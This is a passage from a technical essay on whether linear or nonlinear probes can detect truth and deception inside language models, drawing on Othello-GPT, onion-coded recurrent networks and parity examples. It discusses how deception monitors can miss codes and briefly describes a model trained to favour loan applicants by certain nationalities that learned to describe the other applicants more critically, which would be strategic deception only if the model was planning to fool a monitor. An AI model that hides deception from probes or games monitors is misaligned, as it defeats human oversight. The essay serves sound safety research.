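| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the MLP that had used the old ones. If m is +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and p is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then a disc's colour is m·p, with +1 for black. This is another product label, so a linear probe can't tell black from white even if the model stores m and p as directions. Nanda suspects that Li and colleagues' MLP multiplied m and p.

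The size of the linear probes' error fits this explanation. Averaged over a game, discs cover a little over half the board, so a probe that recognised every empty square but guessed the colour of every disc would be wrong on about 26% of squares. That is not much worse than the linear probes were.

Li and colleagues also had causal evidence. They used gradient descent to change the activations until the MLP probe classified a disc as the other colour, then counted the illegal moves the model predicted for the altered board and the legal moves it missed. The average fell from 2.68 errors to 0.12. This didn't show that the model stored the board nonlinearly, because Nanda and colleagues got an average of 0.10 errors by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, which is a linear edit.

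So an MLP's advantage can come from the researcher's choice of label, and the MLP may compute something the model never computes. Several accuracy gaps between MLP and linear probes in the safety literature have the same structure. For example, Bhandari and colleagues' correctness label and Duszenko's measure of how far a model leans towards the user can both be products of two simpler features.

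No general method exists for finding the right label. Nanda found this one by studying a single neuron that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and the reverse pattern on even moves. A researcher who finds that nonlinear probes detect deception better than linear ones can't easily tell whether a better label would remove the difference.

### A linear probe that reads something else

A linear probe's success also doesn't prove that it reads the intended concept. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows this with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation.

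On ally trials, the secret bit always matches the answer the task calls for. A linear probe trained only on those trials had an AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit on rival trials, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A linear probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, which shows that the bit was still linearly readable. The first probe's low score is therefore not evidence that the model had hidden the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, and it may only have picked up a copy of the bit from the prompt.

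An MLP probe trained on ally trials would have received the same ambiguous labels. If it had matched the linear probe's accuracy on new ally trials, that wouldn't have shown which of the two things either probe was detecting.

Even two linear probes can be equally accurate for different reasons. Jayabahu tested two on Llama-3.1-8B, one trained under the test prompt and one under another prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs were 0.080 and 0.986. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that many probes can reach the same accuracy along different directions, and that accuracy alone can't identify which direction the model uses, if any.

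### One strong direction or many weak ones

A linear probe always produces a single direction w, but the model may not use that direction as a unit. Suppose false statements shift 100 independent features by a small amount each, so that any one feature has an AUROC of only 0.61. A linear probe that adds all 100 has an AUROC of 0.998. The combined shift is one vector in activation space, but the model may never add the features together, and some of them may stop tracking falsehood on other kinds of text.

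Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, tried to measure how much of a truth signal fits on one axis. The data are pairs of statements that differ in one word or phrase, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Vicidomini subtracted one activation in each pair from the other and took the direction along which these differences were largest. The AUROCs for Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

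| Statements | One axis | Full linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of common facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact's facts. Vicidomini argues that the gap grows when the model has learned fewer of the facts, because truth is concentrated along one direction for facts it has learned and is more spread out for facts it hasn't.

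The numbers support this only weakly. The gap grows by 0.011 between the first two rows, which is less than the standard error of about 0.03 for the axis's score on 45 pairs. The trend also reverses if we instead measure the share of the axis's ranking mistakes that the full probe removes, which is 82% on common facts but only 30% on CounterFact.

Vicidomini repeated the CounterFact test on 14 small models and reports that the gap shrinks within each family as the models know more. The two Llama models fit that pattern, and the Qwen models mostly do. In the Gemma pair, the model that knew slightly less had the smaller gap, 0.007 compared with 0.098. The Granite pair also reverses the pattern, but only slightly.

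The jump to 0.203 on mixed data is much larger. Vicidomini attributes it to different kinds of fact having different truth directions. That is plausible, but mixing the datasets can't explain the whole drop, because the axis scored only 0.656 on TruthfulQA alone.

More fundamentally, the gap between the axis and logistic regression doesn't measure how many directions truth has. The axis is similar to a mass-mean direction, while logistic regression can also cancel unrelated variation such as topic. So a gap can appear even when truth has only one direction, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

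The result also depends on which token the probe reads. Vicidomini normally read the activation at the full stop after each statement, where the token is the same in both members of a pair. Without the full stop, the probe read the word that made the statement true or false, and the average gap over six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini concludes that truth looked almost one-dimensional in this case because the axis was picking up the identity of the word.

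### How training can produce a linear code

Ravfogel and colleagues show one way that training can produce a linear code, which makes such a code more plausible. Their toy transformer, described earlier, benefits from telling true statements from false ones because statements of the same kind appear together. Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for this pattern in real text. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled as definitely not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict.

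In the toy model, the vectors for a subject and its correct attribute partly cancel, so a true statement leaves a shorter activation than a false one. Normalisation then rescales the activation to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference along a direction.

A small example shows how. Let every activation have a shared coordinate equal to 1. True statements add nothing else, while false ones add a vector of length 2 that is equally likely to point either way along a second coordinate:

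| Statement | Before normalisation | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| False | (1, 2) or (1, −2) | (0.45, 0.89) or (0.45, −0.89) |

Before normalisation, no flat boundary separates true from false, because the true activation lies exactly between the two false ones. A quadratic probe can still separate them by length. After normalisation, the first coordinate alone is enough to separate them. Ravfogel and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their simplified model. In a version with learned embeddings, linear probes also outperformed always guessing the more common class only after the normalisation step.

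The same information can be encoded nonlinearly at one point in a model and linearly at the next. Most current models normalise the residual stream before each attention or MLP layer processes it, but researchers usually probe the unnormalised version. In principle, an MLP probe could therefore outperform a linear probe on that version even though the next layer receives the concept in linear form.

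In the version with learned embeddings, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. So if a linear probe had failed before then, that would not have shown that the model lacked the facts.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the predicted behaviour in Llama-3-8B. Two false sentences before a factual statement made the correct answer about 4.6 times less likely than two true ones did. Adding the vector that points from the average false activation to the average true one tended to raise the probability of the correct answer. This shows that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't show that Llama acquired the direction in the same way as the toy model. The toy data also contain only one kind of fact.

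### Does the model use the direction?

The claim about use needs an intervention, and the way researchers fit the linear probe can decide whether the intervention works. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, compared linear regression with and without a penalty on large weights. Along each principal component of the activations, the fitted weight is:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the component and the target, σ² is the component's variance, λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose a low-variance component has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001, and a high-variance component has variance 10 and covariance 3. Without a penalty, their weights are 10 and 0.3, so the probe points almost entirely along the low-variance component. With λ/n at 0.1, the low-variance component's weight drops to about 0.01, while the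 other's stays at about 0.30.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on a small transformer that predicts the output of a simple random process. They could calculate the correct internal estimate and what the model should predict if that estimate were changed. The unpenalised probe's squared error in reading the estimate was about one-fortieth of the penalised probe's. But changing the activations along the unpenalised probe's directions barely affected the output, and the error after the intervention was about 110 times as high as with the penalised probe. The unpenalised directions were also almost at right angles to directions trained to control the output.

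They found a similar pattern for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, where interventions along the unpenalised direction did no better than no intervention. The evidence that the unpenalised probe predicted the concept more accurately is weaker for Llama than for the toy model, because they fitted the probe's 4,096 weights to 8,000 examples and tested it on the same examples. A standard correction for overfitting would raise its squared error from 0.07 to roughly 0.28, which is no better than the penalised probe's 0.25. Overfitting can't explain the toy result, because the toy data included every possible sequence up to the maximum length.

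Even a direction that does affect the output may contain parts that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. They ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. The two rankings shared only about 12% of their top features. Removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers on held-out statements, compared with 8.5% for features at the top of only the first ranking and 1.0% for random features.

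The difference between 12.2% and 8.5% is modest, and the test favours the shared features because Tiwari and colleagues chose them partly for their effect on the answer. They also ranked the probe's features without considering how active each one was, and removing an inactive feature changes nothing. When they accounted for activity, the features that contributed most to the probe's score flipped 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the original ranking. This suggests that a probe's weights alone don't reliably show what the model uses, but not that the probe's direction is irrelevant.

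Some accurate probe directions have no detectable effect on a model's output. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that a linear probe on Minerva-7B distinguished true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77, but removing its direction changed the output in only three cases, no more than in a control. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a one-layer Othello model encoded the board linearly but did not use that code to choose moves, while a four-layer model did.

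A model can also use a direction only some of the time. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, Othello-GPT often predicted legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board state. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves in those positions, so it probably had more than one way to choose a move.

### What would strengthen the inference

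An untrained model with the same architecture is a useful baseline. Li and colleagues' MLP probe had an error of at least 25.4% on a randomly initialised Othello-GPT, compared with 1.7% on the trained one. The trained model had evidently done most of the computation needed to track the board, although the MLP still had to work out the colours. Training probes on random labels also helps guard against memorisation.

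The baseline has to be well fitted too. Nanda and colleagues report that a linear probe on an untrained model correctly classified at most 37% of squares. Calling every square empty should score close to 50%, so this baseline probably makes the trained model look better than it should.

Removing a direction can show whether the model's behaviour depends on it, but only if the test measures that behaviour. Lee, Seo and Lim's removal test, for example, measured only whether a new logistic probe would fail, which was guaranteed. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still be using a second copy of the information stored elsewhere. Researchers can check for such a copy by training both linear and nonlinear probes on the activations after the removal.

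Changing a model's activations along a direction, by adding to them or swapping values between two inputs, tests more directly whether that direction affects the output. The test is strongest when researchers can predict the new output in advance, as in Othello, where the rules determine which moves become legal. Researchers usually can't make such exact predictions for deception. Failure to change the output is also weak evidence, because the direction that best detects a concept is not always the best one for steering.

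Interventions are informative only when the method for finding the representation is restricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a test in which researchers transform a model's activations, swap part of the result between two inputs, and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. They prove that if any reversible transformation is allowed, then under fairly weak conditions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, randomly initialised language models passed such a test with 100% accuracy on a task they couldn't do. Allowing only linear transformations avoids this problem, but it assumes that the model stores the concept linearly, which is what the researcher wants to test.

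### The best case for a linear reading

One argument for the linear reading starts from how transformers compute. Each hidden unit in an MLP layer and each attention head begins with a weighted sum of its normalised input, so later parts of the model can use a concept directly if it has its own direction. If the concept exists only as a product of two features, some part of the model has to compute that product before later parts can use it this way. On this view, a linear probe tests whether the next layer can use the concept directly, which is closer to what researchers want to know than whether some MLP could compute it.

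The hypothesis has also passed a test it could have failed. After Li and colleagues published their result, the evidence seemed to favour a nonlinear code. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the MLP probe was computing the board from simpler linear features, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original paper, expected a nonlinear representation. Olah was right, and the linear directions also provided a simple way to control the model's moves.

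Several kinds of evidence suggest that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along a linear direction. Linear probes classify these statements almost perfectly, MLP probes do little better, and moving LLaMA-2's activations along the mass-mean direction changes which statements it treats as true. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe a mechanism that could produce such a direction. A spurious correlation is unlikely to explain all of these results.

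The main objection to the linear representation hypothesis is that researchers can defend it against almost any failure by changing the label. The Othello result avoids this objection because the new label, which replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", was simple and predicted the effects of interventions. A new label that only raised a linear probe's accuracy would be much less convincing.

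Othello-GPT is also a toy model with one exactly defined world. Nanda calls the result moderate evidence for linear representations in general and warns that extending it to language models is speculative. Researchers don't yet have a label for deception that works as well across settings, so equal accuracy from linear and nonlinear probes on one deception dataset is much weaker evidence for a single deception direction.

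## What the comparisons cannot show about worst-case models

Linear and nonlinear probes perform about equally well on most of the models and datasets researchers have tried. More comparisons of this kind won't provide a safety guarantee, because a guarantee would have to cover every model that training could produce, including one whose internal representations suit neither kind of probe. It would also have to cover cases that nobody has labelled.

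### Samples and guarantees

Suppose researchers compare probes on 20 models and find a tie every time. If the 20 were a random sample of the models that matter, the researchers could be 95% confident that less than about 14% of those models are exceptions. That would help someone choose a detector, but it still allows many exceptions. The real samples are also far from random. Most direct comparisons on truth use Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have similar architectures, and nobody can sample models that don't exist yet. Lee and colleagues contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same while researchers gather evidence about it. Each new language model has a new activation space, so a linear code in one model doesn't guarantee a linear code in the next.

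In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) adopt the stricter standard of rejecting a training strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, however unlikely that case is. They do so because a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon after AI passes that level, with little warning and too little time to develop another. Someone who thinks such failures very unlikely may find this standard too strict, but anyone who accepts it should give one good counterexample more weight than dozens of comparisons that end in ties.

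### A code built from magnitudes

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found a counterexample to the claim that networks store everything as directions. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep their memory in a single vector, to read a sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat it. Networks whose memory vector had 64 coordinates repeated 97% of test sequences perfectly, and those with 128 or more made almost no mistakes.

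The larger networks gave each position in the sequence its own part of the vector, which is a linear code. The smallest ones used magnitude instead. A toy model that Csordás and colleagues built shows how this can work:

1. Each symbol has one direction, whatever its position in the sequence.
2. The model adds the first token's vector at full size, the second at 0.4 times that size, the third at 0.16 times, and so on.
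3. To repeat the sequence, it outputs the symbol with the largest component and subtracts that symbol's vector at the matching size.
4. The next token now has the largest component, so the model repeats the third step.

For example, the sequence B, A, C becomes B + 0.4A + 0.16C. The method also works when symbols recur, because each coefficient is larger than all the later ones combined. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the model must remove the outer layers to reach the inner ones.

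A linear probe can't reliably tell whether A is the second token. In sequences of three tokens, A's component takes values such as these:

| Where A appears | Component along A | Is A second? |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 | No |
| Third only | 0.16 | No |
| Second only | 0.4 | Yes |
| First only | 1 | No |
| First and second | 1.4 | Yes |

No single threshold separates the "yes" rows from the "no" rows. Adding the other symbols' components to the linear score doesn't help, because those symbols are interchangeable here and their components always add up to 1.56 minus A's. An MLP can divide the range of A's component into pieces, but it may need many of them. In sequences of nine tokens, A's component has 512 possible values, and the answer for the ninth position switches between "yes" and "no" from each value to the next.

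An onion representation isn't linear under the definition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a feature changes only its intensity. Its tokens combine by addition, but scaling one changes that token's position in the sequence.

### How the linear tests failed

Csordás and colleagues looked for a linear code by learning a rotation of the memory vector and assigning each rotated coordinate to at most one position. They swapped a position's coordinates between two sequences and checked whether the network then repeated the sequence with the swapped token. They also tried assigning coordinates to pairs of neighbouring tokens.

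Their onion intervention instead learned a vector e for each symbol and a size s for each position j. It replaced one symbol with another like this:

h′ = h + sⱼ(e_new − e_old)

They also trained linear and MLP probes to read the whole sequence at once, and an onion probe that peels off one token at a time. These are the success rates:

| Coordinates | Swap single positions | Swap neighbouring pairs | Onion intervention | Linear probe | MLP probe | Onion probe |
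|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% | 2% | 92% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% | 4% | 97% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% | 55% | 100% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With 64 coordinates, the vector contains almost the whole sequence, but the linear and MLP probes score only 1% and 4%. A researcher who compared only those two probes might conclude that most of the information was missing. A prediction probably counts as correct only if every token is right, since guessing a single symbol would succeed about 3% of the time. The linear probe might therefore read the first token well and still score 1%.

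A control experiment makes it unlikely that the linear interventions failed just because the networks were small. Csordás and colleagues trained other 64-coordinate networks that didn't receive their own previous output while repeating the sequence, so they had no easy way to peel off tokens. In those networks, swapping the coordinates for neighbouring pairs worked 95% of the time. The onion intervention's success is weaker evidence on its own, because it also worked on the largest networks, which had a linear code.

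The small networks may have used magnitude because they lacked space. Giving each symbol a separate direction in every position would take 270 directions, while the onion code needs only 30.

It is unclear whether large transformers use anything similar. An onion code suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, but a transformer can use attention to look back at earlier tokens instead of packing them all into one vector. Csordás and colleagues suspect that such codes could arise in transformers, noting that large language models also have to fit an enormous number of features into a relatively small residual stream, but they did not test this.

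Normalisation wouldn't necessarily remove an onion code, because rescaling the whole vector preserves the ratios between the code's layers. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports tentative evidence that activation length carries some grammatical information in transformers that use LayerNorm, but notes that this may not apply to models with other kinds of normalisation, such as the RMSNorm used in Llama and Qwen. Ordinary training produced a code in the recurrent networks that linear and MLP probes both missed, but this is little evidence that a language model stores deception the same way.

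### When the information is there and both probes fail

A simpler example extends the earlier product of two features to many. Suppose an activation contains 20 independent bits, each +1 or −1 and each in its own coordinate. The label, called the parity of the bits, is positive when an even number of them are −1.

Counting the −1s gives the correct label every time. But any 19 of the 20 bits give no information about the label without the last one, which reverses it half the time. As with two features, a linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A fifth-order polynomial trained by logistic regression also learns nothing, because it combines at most five bits at a time.

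An MLP with 20 hidden units can represent the label perfectly. If m is the number of −1s, which is a linear function of the bits, its score is:

s = 1 − 2max(0, m) + 4max(0, m − 1) − 4max(0, m − 2) + … − 4max(0, m − 18) + 4max(0, m − 19)

This zigzags between +1 and −1 as m increases. Finding these weights from examples is difficult. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks with one hidden layer of this kind and notes that, in practice, the parity of all the bits is no easier for gradient methods to learn than the parity of a smaller subset. A training set of 10,000 examples would cover less than 1% of the 1,048,576 possible patterns. Flipping any single bit of a pattern reverses its label, so a kernel probe that relies on similar examples would be misled.

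The task can be even harder when the label depends on an unknown subset of the bits. According to *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), researchers believe that finding the right k of n bits from even slightly noisy labels takes a number of steps that grows as n to a power proportional to k. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that without noise, other algorithms can find the subset easily by treating each example as an equation and solving the equations together. So a small MLP may fail because of how it is trained, rather than because it lacks information or hidden units.

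The example assumes that every pattern of bits is equally likely. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* (2023) describes networks that learn parities when the inputs have more structure, which real activations surely have. An MLP might therefore do better on a real model than in this example.

A tie between two probes is more dangerous at a high score than at 0.5, where a researcher would at least suspect that they had missed something. Suppose a model marks 95% of its lies along one direction and the other 5% only by a parity of 20 bits. A linear probe and a small MLP could each rank the 95% above every honest reply and the other 5% at random. Both would then have an AUROC of 0.975 and miss the same lies.

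### Cases that nobody can label

In those examples, someone knows the right label. Safety researchers worry most about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have examples of this kind of deception that they can label with confidence.

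They compare this with deception in animals. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may just have learned that whining gets the door opened, whereas a poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent believes. A model's habit can look much like a bluff from the outside. In one experiment they discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. This would be strategic deception only if the model was planning to fool the monitor, and it might just have picked up a habit.

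Role-play causes a similar problem. In a test by Smith and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. It denied the breach but also narrated its own posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When they asked it who had most likely written prompts like this, it often named AI safety researchers or engineers.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. They think the prompt had changed its belief about its identity, in which case its claim to be Qwen wasn't a lie. Deception probes have struggled on models with hidden goals, but it is unclear whether those models are lying either, because researchers still have to establish what they believe.

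Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clearer when the reasoning states a plan to deceive. But they count deception as honesty when the model doesn't write down its plan, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting only written plans. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether probes work on strategic deception, not that probes will fail on it.

Christiano and colleagues describe a problem that would remain even if every label were correct. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second component, the reporter, uses the AI's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Its developers train it on cases that people can check, and two very different reporters would do equally well:

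- The direct translator reports what the AI's internal state implies about the diamond.
- The human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe.

A direct translator reports what the AI knows, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe. Their answers differ only when the AI knows something that the person doesn't, for example that a thief has replaced a diamond with a convincing fake. Mistakes in the labels favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and a perfect direct translator matches only 9,900.

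A truth probe is a kind of reporter, and it could learn to predict whether a person would call a statement true instead of whether it is true. Levinstein and Herrmann raise a similar worry about easily verified statements. A tie between a linear probe and an MLP doesn't rule this out, because both could have learned what people believe. Language models learn from human writing, so their activations may well contain that information in a linear form.

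One remedy is to have people set up the deception themselves, so that they know the answer even when an observer wouldn't. In the version Christiano and colleagues consider, a person tampers with the camera and then labels the result. This would expose a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks for every trick a person could devise. That reporter would still miss tampering that relied on physics no human knows. The example is hypothetical, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find, but it shows that success on cases people can check can't rule out this failure.

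### Does the model have to decode it too?

One objection to all these examples is that a code has to be useful to the model. To use the encoded information, the model has to decode it in some later layer, and a probe on that layer might find it. This is a good reason to probe many layers.

But decoding doesn't always make everything readable at once. The onion networks decode one token, output it, and only then make the next token easy to read. A model also has an advantage over the people probing it, because its decoder is already in its weights. In the parity example, the model could compute the label immediately with 20 hidden units, while a researcher would have to learn the same weights from labelled examples.

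A model might also deceive without computing that it is being deceptive. Smith and colleagues compare this with a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece clears the way for another to attack. The program can find each such move through general search, without an internal feature for "discovered attack". They think this exact mechanism is unlikely in language models but suggest that models that reason in hidden vectors instead of words might come closer to it. The objection therefore applies to information the model uses, which may not include the concept the operator wants to detect.

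### Do awkward codes waste space?

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022) suspect that nonlinear codes are generally inefficient for neural networks. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, 2026) show that saving space can instead favour a nonlinear readout. They assume that each feature has a direction and that an activation is the sum of the features active in a text. They ask how many coordinates a model needs for a decoder to recover every feature accurately.

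A linear decoder picks up interference from the other active features. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by about 1/√d, so k active features can together cause an error of up to about k/√d. Keeping that error small requires d to grow roughly as k². A nonlinear decoder can work out which other features are active and allow for them, so d only has to grow roughly in proportion to k. For m possible features, leaving out constants, the requirements are:

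- nonlinear decoder: k log(m/k) coordinates are enough
- linear decoder: at least (k² / log k) log(m/k) coordinates

With a billion possible features and 100 active at once, these formulas give about 1,600 and 35,000. The formulas omit constants that could change both numbers a lot, but the gap widens as more features become active. A billion features may be plausible. Anthropic found 13 million in one Claude model and estimated that there were at least 100 times as many, because the model had information about individual coffee shops in San Francisco, while the features it found covered only some of the city's neighbourhoods.

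A safety probe could still work despite this result. Garg and colleagues also prove that a linear decoder can handle a number of features that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates, as long as few are active at once. Their lower bound applies when every feature must be readable in every allowed combination, but a model could give a few important features well-separated directions and let the rest overlap. It might do this for a common concept such as "this request is harmful". There is less reason to expect it for a form of deception that rarely appeared in training.

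### Does training favour linear codes?

The strongest reason for optimism is that researchers keep finding linear representations in ordinary models. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training a model to predict the next token by gradient descent encourages these representations. Its proof covers a simplified part of that training, with one set of vectors held fixed.

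The theory also doesn't fully match the evidence. Lee and colleagues note that the existing proofs apply only to a model's last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. They also cite work that found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in training text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and chief executives. If that pattern extends to safety concepts, the cases that researchers have seen least may also be the hardest for linear probes to detect.

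Experiments during training offer some further support. In the swapping test described earlier, Sutter and colleagues found that nonlinear transformations gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, while the match with linear ones followed the network's performance more closely. They see this as an intuitive reason to favour the linear hypothesis but could not turn it into a formal argument. The linear match also sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so the linear transformation may have learned part of the task.

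Language models tend to represent concepts linearly, so linear probes are a sensible first choice for ordinary models. But there are exceptions, such as the onion networks, and training pressure can also weaken probes that used to work.
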